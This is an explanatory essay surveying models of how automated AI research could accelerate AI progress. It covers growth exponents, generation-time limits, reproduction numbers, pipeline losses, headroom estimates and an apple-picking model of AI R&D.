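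Yudkowsky had asked about one of these steps in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, in reply to a commenter who thought that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. He imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from 1998, and then computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could use the machines but not learn how they worked. He asked how much each change would slow down or speed up the next generation of chips. He couldn't answer, since he didn't work at Intel, but it is the right kind of question because it changes the engineers' tools while keeping their knowledge fixed. A growth record can't separate the two, because tools and knowledge improve together.

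Money adds further loops because more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI. The exact condition is more complicated when several stocks build up at once, but Cunningham and colleagues reduce it to another sum with a threshold of 1, assuming that investment rises in proportion to output. With fully automated research and L = CA, the software loop contributes r to this sum. If r is 0.8, the software loop would die out on its own, but economic loops contributing more than 0.2 would bring the total above 1.

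Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth*, found that these contributions could matter a great deal. In their simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5 per cent automation in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. They called the simulation simple, and the six-year estimate is much less certain than the general point that weak feedback loops can reinforce each other.

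Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate* also treats the loops separately. It gives a subjective probability of about 50 per cent that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress without the others. The corresponding figures are about 65 per cent for better chip technology and about 80 per cent for producing more chips. These two loops are likely to be slower, though, because someone has to design the chips or build the factories.

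### Why full automation doesn't settle the question

A common argument treats the automation of AI research as the decisive event. The slides for *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) open with a quoted claim that once models can automate AI research, "that's enough". Good reasoned the same way in his argument for an intelligence explosion.

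Self-sustaining acceleration depends on how much faster research goes when the technology improves, not just on whether AI can do the research. In the example with β at 0.75, AI does all the work and growth still slows. Automation would nevertheless have a large effect at the start. If it multiplied research labour by ten, progress would become about four times as fast, and the growth rate would then decline from that higher level. People at the time could easily mistake the jump for the start of self-sustaining acceleration.

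Even an r above 1 may not be enough. Jones's equation assumes that doubling the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce is. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, considers this implausible and gives the example of a robot factory in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. A million AI researchers would also need different plans and ways to learn from one another's results.

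Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research effort a project can use at once. This limit rises as the tools for dividing and combining work improve. If it rises as fast as the AI workforce, the usual threshold still applies. If it rises more slowly, an explosion takes longer, and if it rises slowly enough, automation raises the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Historical estimates of r can't distinguish these outcomes, because human research has probably never had enough workers for this limit to be the main constraint. He adds that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and records immediately. But there is still a limit after a large one-time improvement in coordination.

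Full automation isn't strictly necessary either. Suppose human and AI researchers are interchangeable, the number of people is fixed, and λ and β are again 0.6 and 0.5. A 1 per cent rise in efficiency adds 1 per cent to AI labour, but it adds less to total labour if people do part of the work. The growth exponent is then 0.5 plus 0.6 times the AI share:

| AI labour per unit of human labour | AI share of research labour | Growth exponent |
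|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.95 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.00 |
| 11 | 92% | 1.05 |
| no human labour | 100% | 1.10 |

Progress becomes super-critical when AI supplies five-sixths of the labour. Below that share, percentage growth slows if nothing else increases, even when AI does three-quarters of the work. Progress could therefore be on either side of the threshold when AI writes a high share of the code.

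Research tasks aren't fully interchangeable, though, and a project that can't do one essential task gains little from doing the others faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes this limit in its model, in which some tasks always remain for people. An explosion then requires both that AI's efficiency at the tasks it can already do grows fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of research, and that the share of tasks only people can do shrinks fast enough.

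Neither kind of progress can replace the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only humans can do limit overall progress. If AI only learns new tasks, the same chips are spread across more of them and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow. With λ at 0.6, β at 0.5, and tasks that can partly substitute for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.6), an explosion would require the human-only share of tasks to fall by more than about a fifth with each doubling of the technology. This condition depends on the speed of automation, so an explosion could begin while some essential tasks still required people.

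### Flatline or blow up

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that an AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking should either "peter out rapidly" or "go FOOM", his term for an explosive rise. An outcome in between would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, and he thought AI was unlikely to pass through this "soft takeoff keyhole".

He reasoned that past progress came from a nearly constant source of effort. Evolution improved brains, and human brains of an unchanging basic design improved technology. Feeding the results back into the source changes the equation, just as reinvesting the interest on a bond turns steady income into compound growth. Moore's law was exponential with human researchers, and he thought "it would be really odd if it stayed exponential" once the improving computers did the research.

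The mathematics supports him if the growth exponent, p, is fixed. Steady exponential growth requires p to be exactly 1, which in the Jones model means λ must equal β. Economists call this a knife edge, because growth keeps slowing if p is any lower and reaches infinity in a finite time if p is any higher.

But the threshold at p = 1 is only sharp over an unlimited time. If the first doubling takes 12 months, ten doublings take 124 months when p is 0.99, 120 when it is 1 and 116 when it is 1.01. Nobody could tell these apart in real data, and even with p at 1.01 the blow-up would be 145 years away. A fairly wide range of exponents therefore produces growth that looks steady for a decade or more.

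Yudkowsky gave a different version in the discussion below the essay, writing that "the AI will not hit the human timescale keyhole". In this version, progress will seem to people either so slow that it is stuck or too fast to follow. This claim is about speed, which depends on the constant k as well as on p. One commenter raised the related objection that the rate in an exponential equation can take any value, and no line separates fast from slow.

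Another commenter thought Yudkowsky contradicted himself by calling the middle course unlikely while saying that no mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff quantitatively. Yudkowsky replied that predicting exactly where an asteroid will go is a different problem from estimating the size of the region it must pass through to hit the Earth. The distinction is fair, but a small target is unlikely to be hit only if the asteroid isn't already heading towards it. The argument therefore needs evidence about which exponents are likely, and the essay's evidence, mainly from human evolution and computer hardware, is too indirect to show this.

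The assumption of a fixed exponent is a bigger problem, because the exponent changes along an S-curve. When people and AI shared the research, it rose from 0.5 to nearly 1.1 as AI took over the work. It falls again when improvements run out. For the S-curve of gains worked through earlier, the elasticity dropped below 1 at a capability of 4 and kept falling. If AI development goes through both changes, the exponent rises above the threshold of 1 and later falls back below it, so progress can flatline, accelerate and flatline again without a finely tuned law of diminishing returns.

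A changing exponent can also avoid both of Yudkowsky's outcomes without any ceiling. Ord gives the example dA/dt = A log(A), where the exponent stays above 1 but falls towards it. Growth is faster than any exponential, yet A never becomes infinite in a finite time. This could happen if each AI researcher's contribution grew with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, because they learned a little from one another. Ord considers such growth a narrow possibility, since even mild duplication of effort or ideas becoming harder to find could easily prevent it.

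Yudkowsky accepted that physical limits would eventually stop an AI's improvement. He thought this made no difference to his prediction if the limits lay far above the human brain, and he asked why the easy improvements should run out near the human level instead of well beyond it. An S-curve with that much room could look like an explosion before it flattened, but only if the exponent p is high enough. If the first doubling takes a year and the curve flattens after ten doublings, the doubling time would by then have fallen only to about six months with p at 1.1, but to under nine hours with p at 2.

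## How delays and limited headroom end a super-critical period

If the exponent in a growth equation stays above 1, capability reaches infinity at a finite time. No real technology reaches infinite capability, because each improvement takes time to produce and improvements eventually run out. Toby Ord and Mikhail Burtsev built models with these limits in 2026, and in both, runaway growth turns into an S-curve.

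### Ever shorter generations

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) started from the price of computing power, which was halving about every four years. He assumed that the rate of this decline was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the price would halve every two years. The same budget would then buy more artificial scientists, who would bring the price down even faster.

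In his equations, the speed at which this community grows eventually rises with the square of its size. This means the growth exponent is 2, so the community reaches infinite size in a finite time. If each year's budget could buy the equivalent of a tenth of the human community at the starting price, this would take about 11 years. With a tenth of that budget, it would take only about 21 years.

Solomonoff warned that such infinities usually mean the equations no longer hold. The price of computing had kept falling because engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits, and he had only "faith" that undiscovered technologies would continue the trend. He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years.

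*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* simplifies the example to a series of doublings. AI researchers run on the computers they improve, and the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. All later doublings, however many there are, happen before the end of the fourth year.

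Ord uses the series to highlight the generation time, which is how long one trip round the feedback loop takes. In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, every improvement feeds back at once, whereas developers have to finish an AI system before it can help build the next one. With p = 2, k = 1 and A starting at 1, capability reaches infinity after one year. If the gain arrives only once a year, capability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. That is much faster than exponential growth, and the doubling time shrinks towards zero, but capability is finite on every date.

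Ord proved that growth in such steps reaches infinity in a finite time only if capability eventually passes every limit and the generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.

The series that starts with two years and halves each time meets the first condition because its sum is finite. If generation n instead takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the total time is infinite, so no amount of progress per generation could produce a singularity. The sceptic's series of AIs with IQs of 180, 190 and 195 fails the other condition, because it could run through infinitely many generations in a year and still never pass 200.

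The theorem distinguishes infinite growth from finite growth, but finite growth can still be extremely fast. In the 12/n series, the millionth generation would finish after just over 14 years.

### A floor under the generation time

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The table shows what a minimum does to the series of doublings that begins with two years, one year and six months:

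| Shortest possible generation | Capability after 4 years | Capability after 5 years | Later growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| no minimum | infinite | – | – |
| 1 month | 64 times the start | 262,144 times | 4,096-fold |
| 3 months | 32 times | 512 times | 16-fold |
| 6 months | 16 times | 64 times | 4-fold |

If there is any minimum time between generations, the singularity disappears and growth becomes exponential, at a rate that depends heavily on that minimum. This assumes that each generation doubles capability. If each one added a fixed amount instead, capability would eventually grow linearly.

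The minimum delay differs from loop to loop. Ord's examples range from decades for a successor to the most advanced chip-printing method, to months for a better way of training the base model, to seconds for a better scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and organises its work. A model could rewrite its scaffold thousands of times a day, but the improvements would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. The speed of the fastest loop is therefore a poor guide to how quickly AI as a whole can improve.

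More chips don't necessarily speed up the slower loops. Trammell points out that some calculations in training runs and experiments must wait for earlier ones to finish. Extra chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but shortening a single experiment takes technical advances such as faster chips.

Training a new model from scratch is an obvious candidate for the minimum delay. But training time need not stay fixed, because developers can use some of their efficiency gains to finish training sooner instead of making the model more capable. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the effect of retraining with a spreadsheet model. In this model, an explosion that begins with a 100-day training run takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and lasts more than 10 months unless the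 inputs are very extreme. With a 30-day run, it takes about twice as long and lasts more than seven months. Progress still accelerates in this model despite the delay.

Ord combines a minimum generation time with a limit on capability, which gives growth four phases. At first, people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall towards machine speed and growth becomes faster than exponential. When generation times reach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, the improvements run out and capability levels off. The growth rate rises only while generation times are falling, so the acceleration can end while capability is still far below its limit.

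The plateau could lie at very different heights. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could lose a game from a bad enough position. But AI might stall much earlier because it reaches the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, becomes too complex to improve further, or lacks training data on some subjects. A system that stalled for lack of data could be brilliant in some fields and poor in others. Ord criticises the unstated assumption that an intelligence explosion ends only at the limits of intelligence itself.

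Researchers can't tell from local measurements whether an explosion will follow, because Ord's two conditions apply to the entire series of generations and local measurements cover only a short stretch of it. Measurements of capability are also noisy, and a tiny difference near the thresholds changes the outcome. Ord would also want evidence on how quickly, and how far, generation times can fall. He suggests that governments might require leading developers to report those times.

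A finite growth rate can still be unsafe. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, a decade's progress would take one year.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev approaches the same problem from the other side, by asking when the feedback is strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of research. His answer is a reproduction number, a term more familiar from epidemics, where an infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case. For AI research it has three ingredients:

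- **Recursive gain** is how strongly better AI would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way.
- **Operational closure** is the share of that gain that survives the development pipeline. Some AI-generated ideas fail their tests, wait for review or never reach the next model.
- **Hardness** is how quickly research productivity falls as the easier improvements run out.

The reproduction number is the gain multiplied by the surviving share, divided by the hardness. AI development is super-critical when this number is above 1.

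The surviving share can be high even when people evaluate and integrate AI-generated work, if they do so efficiently enough to pass on most of its value. A fully automated laboratory could still pass on very little if most of its results failed evaluation.

In Burtsev's simulations, capability x is 0 today and 1 at the limit of the current research approach. In the case he calls weakly super-critical, the gain is 3, so a rise of 0.01 in x would raise research productivity by about 3 per cent if the pipeline lost nothing. The share that survives the pipeline is 1/(1 + e^(−10x)), where 10 sets the steepness. The hardness is 2/(1 − x), where 2 is the hardness exponent, so at x = 0 the added difficulty from a rise of 0.01 lowers productivity by about 2 per cent.

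| Capability x | Surviving share | Gain after losses | Hardness | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.11 | 75% | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 88% | 2.64 | 2.50 | 1.06 |
| 0.30 | 95% | 2.86 | 2.86 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 99% | 2.98 | 4.00 | 0.74 |
| 0.80 | 100% | 3.00 | 10.00 | 0.30 |

At the start, half the gain is lost, and the feedback is too weak to bring the number above 1. The share of the gain that gets through then rises faster than the hardness, and the number passes 1 near x = 0.11. It peaks at about 1.06 near x = 0.2. By then most of the gain gets through, so the share has little room to rise. The hardness keeps growing, and the number drops below 1 near x = 0.30.

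The super-critical period would also end with other values. If hardness grows without bound near x = 1 and the gain does not, the reproduction number must fall towards zero. A new research approach could move the limit outwards, but within any one approach the period has to end.

The start is less well supported. The formula for the surviving share is an S-curve, and Burtsev placed today's AI exactly at its midpoint, where the curve is steepest, without a measurement that supports this.

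### Why the onset may be invisible

The weak case is super-critical for about five years, but progress hardly changes speed during that time. Ignoring the delay in the loop, progress slows to 97.5 per cent of its starting speed by x = 0.11, then recovers to 99.3 per cent by x = 0.30 before slowing again. No benchmark could detect an acceleration that small. By Burtsev's formula, a small head start would take well over a century to double even when the reproduction number is at its peak.

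The feedback still has a large effect, since without it progress at x = 0.30 would have slowed to 49 per cent of its starting speed. Steady progress therefore does not mean that AI is contributing little.

Fast progress is poor evidence that AI development is super-critical. In Burtsev's basic model, more researchers, money or computing power speed everything up by the same factor and leave the reproduction number unchanged. A loop with a gain of 0.5 is never super-critical, yet with ten times the baseline effort it would reach x = 0.5 in under two and a half years. That is faster than his strongest super-critical case, which takes four and a half years with baseline effort.

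The delay in the loop also limits how fast growth can be. However much effort developers add, a small head start can grow by at most a factor of the reproduction number each time round the loop. With a reproduction number of 2 and a delay of six months, it can at most double every six months, or quadruple in a year. To go faster, developers would have to shorten the delay or strengthen the feedback. This limit is closely related to Ord's minimum generation time. Burtsev notes that limits on coordinating parallel research could take effect even earlier.

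To compare different strengths of feedback, Burtsev changed only the gain, keeping the delay at half a year. He marked x = 0.5 as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a specified range of tasks, and x = 0.8 as superintelligence.

| Gain | Peak reproduction number | Range of x where super-critical | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
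| 0 | 0 | none | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | none | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 0.11 to 0.30 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 0 to 0.67 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 0 to 0.87 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

A gain of 0.5, far too weak to be super-critical, still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. Stronger feedback shortens the gap between AGI and superintelligence much more than the wait for AGI, because its effects build up over time. With a gain of 15, AI passes both markers within half a year, while still super-critical, but with a gain of 3 the super-critical period ends before AI reaches either.

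Burtsev calls the parameters illustrative, and the years in the table are not forecasts. He set the 24-year baseline so that AGI without feedback would arrive in 2050, roughly in line with expert surveys. No direct estimates exist for the gain, the hardness exponent or the steepness of the surviving share, so he chose values that show different kinds of behaviour. The dates for AGI and superintelligence also depend on where he put the two markers. The more reliable result is that a super-critical period can be weak or strong, can come before or after a given level of capability, and ends in every case.

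### Losses in the development pipeline

Nathan Lambert's essay for Interconnects is largely about the share of the gain that is lost. He expects "lossy self-improvement", in which AI becomes central to building AI but friction keeps progress closer to linear than exponential. He draws on the "complexity brake", an older idea from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen that progress in understanding intelligence makes further progress harder.

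Some of the loss occurs because AI agents are best at improving a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, and a lower error doesn't always make a model more useful to people. Lambert says that in the later stages of training, more than 90 per cent of the challenge is gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without making the model worse at other things. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which he considers a very different skill from optimising one measure.

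Some of the benefit of running many agents at once is also lost, because agents built on similar models tend to propose similar solutions and somebody has to direct them. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a tenth of a job must be done one step at a time, no number of parallel workers can finish the job more than ten times as fast. A smaller obstacle he mentions is that people in AI companies will keep deciding who gets the expensive computing power.

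In Burtsev's terms, these frictions lower the gain or the share that survives, which reduces the reproduction number, but not necessarily below 1. In the case with a gain of 3, a further loss of 6 per cent would prevent any super-critical period. With a gain of 15, the loop could lose another 80 per cent and still become super-critical for a while. Lambert doesn't estimate the total loss, so readers can't tell from his list of frictions whether the reproduction number for AI development is above or below 1.

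Burtsev's argument is stronger if the losses grow as AI does more of the research. Suppose people must approve every result and can check only a hundred a week. Once agents produce more than that, doubling their output halves the share that gets through, and the extra work adds nothing. Burtsev allows for this by letting that share depend on the volume of research as well as on capability. AI could relieve the bottleneck by doing some of the checking, but only if its judgement were good enough.

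Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* answers a similar objection about training data. Developers now get much of their best data from people, but this source stops being useful once AI is better than people at the task. AI would then have to produce better data than any that exists. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, partly because reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, can already produce better-than-human data. This argument is persuasive for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, but less so for the kind of research judgement Lambert has in mind.

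Lambert has since raised his expectations of how good AI will be at engineering. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts that within a few years models will be superhuman at engineering large computing systems. He thinks this will make experiments far easier without making the resulting models "dramatically different in nature".

Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved the other way after watching AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to verify. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects automated research to compress so much progress into one year that AI will equal the best experts in every field by 2030. Much of the disagreement is about whether skill at problems with checkable answers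 carries over to choosing good research problems.

### How much headroom is left

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate how much AI software can still improve. Their simulation begins when AI can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Computing power then stays fixed, so all further progress comes from better software, including algorithms and training data.

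The model represents headroom by lowering the return to research, r, by the same amount each time software doubles, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. The super-critical period ends well before then, when r falls to 1. If r starts at 1.2, this happens after a sixth of the doublings, and progress slows over the remaining five-sixths. If r starts at 3.6, progress accelerates for almost three-quarters of the doublings.

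They drew the main inputs at random from these ranges and ran the simulation many times:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Return to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Headroom, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The median estimate of r started at 1.4, based on image-recognition software. Five adjustments, including one for the lack of new computing power, raised it to as high as 4 and then lowered it to 1.2.

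The headroom estimate compares AI training with human learning. By one estimate, a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 calculations, while training the AI in this scenario is assumed to take 10^28. That leaves room for about four factors of ten of improvement before AI learns as efficiently as a person, or two to six allowing for uncertainty.

The paper then estimates how far people are from the best possible learner. People live too briefly to make full use of their brains' capacity to learn, and they spend much of their time on things unrelated to their work. Their teaching materials could be better, and evolution had to build a learning system out of slow cells. Multiplying guesses for these and other limitations gives a further 4 to 14 factors of ten. The paper lowers the upper figure to 10 because 14 seems extreme and may count some gains twice.

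The resulting range of 6 to 16 is the weakest part of the simulation. The largest historical gain they cite is only two factors of ten, a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They call the distance to the ceiling "a massive remaining uncertainty".

The simulation gives a 57 per cent chance that at least three years of AI progress, at the recent rate, happen within one year, and an 18 per cent chance that at least ten years' worth do. When Forethought ran a version in which AI gradually speeds up research before it can do all the research itself, these figures rose to 59 and 32 per cent. Thirty years of progress in one year would require about 30 orders of magnitude of headroom or an entirely new approach to AI.

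Much of the chance of fitting three or ten years of AI progress into one comes from the initial speed-up. In the simulation, software accounts for half of recent AI progress, so making three years of overall progress in one year requires software to advance six times as fast as before. There is a 60 per cent chance that the initial speed-up alone is at least that large. Ten years of progress requires a factor of 20, and the chance of that is 17 per cent. Over a full year, runs in which feedback accelerates progress nearly cancel out those in which progress slows.

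The feedback has a much clearer effect on short bursts. The simulation gives a 41 per cent chance of three years' progress within four months, whereas a constant speed-up would give 21 per cent. The chance of ten years' progress in four months is 12 per cent, and no constant speed-up in the assumed range could produce that much.

The assumption that r falls steadily is also a guess. Forethought accepts that returns might worsen much sooner, perhaps because many of the remaining improvements require huge experiments that the fixed supply of computing power can't support. The acceleration would then be brief even if the ceiling were far away. Alternatively, returns might stay near their present level until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling. Progress could then accelerate through almost all of the headroom and stop quite suddenly.

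## Several S-curves at once

A single S-curve models AI development as one activity. In practice, development involves many kinds of work, and AI doesn't become useful at all of them at the same time. It may fix most of the bugs in a training program while helping little with choosing research questions. How fast AI improves then depends on how the gains from different kinds of work combine. If they add or multiply, progress can be rapid even while AI is poor at some of the work, but if a project has to wait for its slowest part, gains elsewhere soon stop speeding it up.

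### Ten kinds of work

Jay divided AI development into ten kinds of work in four areas:

| Area | Kind of work | How AI could help |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Bug fixes | Find mistakes in the code that trains models |
| Software | Supporting tools | Write programs that show what is going on in a training run |
| Software | Automated experiments | Turn a researcher's idea into a small test and run it |
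| Software | Closed-loop optimisation | Speed up code where a quick measurement shows whether a change worked |
| Hardware | Chip design | Arrange the components on a chip |
| Hardware | Data-centre layout | Plan networks, power and cooling |
| Data | Cleaning and ordering | Remove poor text and sort the rest by difficulty |
| Data | Synthetic data | Write many new examples and keep the best |
| Concepts | Finding existing ideas | Search papers and records of old experiments |
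| Concepts | New research ideas | Propose original changes that are expensive to test |

Some of this work takes little intelligence. Training code often contains mistakes, and models learn in spite of them, so an AI that finds and fixes them can speed up training. Supporting tools can be simple too. In 2019 Jay trained a vision model to recognise ripe apples and wrote a program that listed its worst errors. He used the list to find patterns, such as failures when bright light reflected off the fruit, and work out where his training data was weak.

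The curve for new research ideas might look more like a step than an S. Jay argued that AI adds little here as long as its judgement is worse than people's and research is limited by computing power for experiments, not by ideas, because nobody would spend scarce chips on second-rate proposals. Once AI's proposals are better than those of the best researchers, they would get computing power first, and he thought the gains might then come very suddenly.

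For each kind of work, Jay drew a curve with AI's skill at that work on the horizontal axis and the resulting improvement in AI on the vertical axis. He marked his guesses of where AI stood at the end of 2024 and 2025, and where it would stand at the end of 2026.

His inference that many steep curves at once mean very rapid progress works if the gains add up. Whether their combined slope exceeds 1, the level at which development becomes super-critical, depends on how close together the curves are. Suppose there are ten kinds of work, and an extra unit of AI capability adds at most 0.15 units to its successor through any one of them. No single curve then comes near a slope of 1, but if all ten are steepest at the same capability, their slopes add up to 1.5. The combined slope is lower if AI learns the ten kinds of work one after another. If the curves are logistic and each is 0.6 units high,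 it peaks at about 0.59 when their midpoints are one unit of capability apart, and at about 1.02 when they are half a unit apart.

Jay's drawings can't show the spacing between the curves, because each curve has its own horizontal axis. Adding the curves requires knowing how AI's skill at each kind of work rises with its general ability. The categories also overlap, as Jay acknowledged. He thought automated experiments were arguably a kind of supporting tool, and counting the same gain in both categories would exaggerate the total.

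He also pointed out that people naturally list work that they or AI already do. Such a list leaves out research that only a much stronger AI could do. The curves for that research might start to rise just as the others flatten, so the list probably understates late progress. The same habit could overstate progress today, because a list of jobs that AI can help with will show many steep curves even if it omits the job that limits overall progress.

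### Adding, multiplying and waiting

Jay's online tool, the *Recursive Self-Improvement S-Curve Estimator*, lets users move the marks and weight each kind of work by its importance. It then draws a combined curve, the weighted average of the gains. An average doesn't account for one kind of work holding back the others. Suppose two kinds of work matter equally, and AI makes one of them ten times as fast without affecting the other. The average speed-up is 5.5, but a project that needs a month of each, one after the other, goes from two months to 1.1, a speed-up of about 1.8.

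Other gains multiply. If a better mix of training data halves the number of calculations a model needs, and better code runs each calculation twice as fast, training becomes four times as fast.

Research probably falls somewhere between the case where gains multiply and the case where fast tasks wait for slow ones, and its position greatly affects how much AI can speed it up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research in which AI does some tasks and people do the rest. Suppose AI does half the tasks at unlimited speed, and people move all their time to the other half. If extra output on some tasks can't make up for a shortage on others, research goes at most twice as fast. If it partly can, to the degree used in the paper's calibration, the limit is 5.9 times. When AI does nine-tenths of the tasks, the two limits are 10 times and about 370 times.

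The paper uses the model to estimate two returns, both of which must exceed 1 for an explosion. The return for efficiency is how many times the AI workforce doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, and the return for capability is how many times the limit set by human-only tasks doubles. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). The smaller return, rather than the average of the two, determines the outcome, and an explosion followed in only 49 per cent of simulated cases.

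Efficiency had the smaller return in 80 per cent of the cases. None of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Better data on the larger return would therefore improve the forecast little. The 49 per cent also leaves out any shortage of computing power for training or experiments, so it is an estimate of whether AI labour alone could be enough for an explosion.

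### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help with some parts of model training more than others, and that this will cause "growth spurts". Their simplest example has two necessary processes whose computing costs add:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall algorithmic efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. AI helps improve only A₂. If both start at 1, A is 0.5. A tenfold gain in A₂ raises A to 0.91, 1.8 times its starting value, and a hundredfold gain raises it 1.98-fold. No gain in A₂ can more than double A, because A₁ stays at 1.

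A spurt can go further if the process that AI improves accounts for most of the cost at first. To see whether progress accelerates, we can add up the feedback loops as before. Suppose existing discoveries contribute 0.5, and the loop through AI capability would contribute 1.2 if every gain in A₂ became an equal percentage gain in A. The fraction of each gain that gets through equals the process's current share of the cost. That share shrinks as the process gets cheaper, which subtracts the other process's share from the total. With a share of 90 per cent, the total is 0.5 + 1.2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.48.

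| Share of cost from the process AI improves | Overall efficiency compared with the start | Total feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0 times | 1.48 |
| 80% | 2.0 times | 1.26 |
| 68% | 3.2 times | 1.00 |
| 50% | 5.0 times | 0.60 |

Acceleration ends once overall efficiency has risen 3.2-fold, although the ceiling is tenfold. Researchers who measured the feedback at the start would find it well above the threshold, but they could not tell from that measurement how soon it would fall. Acceleration could resume if AI started to improve the other process.

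A spurt can also end because the work has a low ceiling. If the code that runs a model's calculations uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, perfect code could only double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new architectures, where results are hard to check. If the easily checked work also tends to have low ceilings, its rapid early gains will be a poor guide to progress in other work.

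### The apple-picking model

Even within one kind of work, some improvements are easier for AI than others. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare these improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of the apples but pick slowly. AI agents pick quickly but reach only the lower ones, and each more capable generation reaches higher. The share of apples still on the tree is

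λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples that the agents can reach, x_H and x_A are spending on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The part before the plus sign counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the part after it counts the high ones.

Suppose agents can reach 60 per cent of the apples and, for the same money, find them five times as fast as people do:

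| Money spent | Picked by people alone | Picked by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 59% |
| 1.8 | 83% | 60% |

The agents start faster, but people overtake them. Cunningham and Shetty rate an agent by the point where people catch up with it, which is 0.9 in this example. Doubling the budget from there hardly helps the agents, so one agent can be worth as much as one person while two agents are worth much less than two people. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that the agents of March 2026 could improve leading algorithms by as much as a professional would in "about 1 week". Elsewhere in the essay they give a figure of around a month, so the estimate is rough.

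An agent's rating also depends on who has worked on the tree before. Agents contribute a lot to an algorithm that only people have improved, but much less to one that similar agents have already improved. The apple-picking model can represent this difference because it counts low and high apples separately, unlike growth equations that summarise all past progress in one number.

In the example, the best plan is to spend the first 0.36 on agents, which pick half of all the apples, and everything after that on people. Each unit of money spent on people then removes the same percentage of the remaining apples as it would have without the agents. A new generation of agents therefore brings a single jump in progress, after which the old rate returns. In the earlier growth equations, by contrast, more capable AI permanently raises the speed of research.

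Real progress would probably look smoother than a series of jumps, because developers release models often and AI also makes human researchers faster. The S-curve model leaves out that speedup, as well as the possibility that human discoveries create new easy improvements for the agents to find. For example, a new architecture might bring a hundred small adjustments within the agents' reach, and each discovery of that kind would give them a fresh start.

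The jumps can still add up to self-sustaining acceleration if the apples are improvements to AI itself. Each generation of agents picks every apple it can reach, and what it picks determines how high the next generation can reach. Whether the gains grow depends on how dense the apples are just above the agents' current reach. If people's reach is 100 points and picking another 1 per cent of the crop raises the next generation's reach by half a point, then one more point of reach must bring in more than 2 per cent of the crop for the gains to grow. By the model's equations, if people have already picked half of the higher apples, the tree has to be twice as dense to have the same effect.

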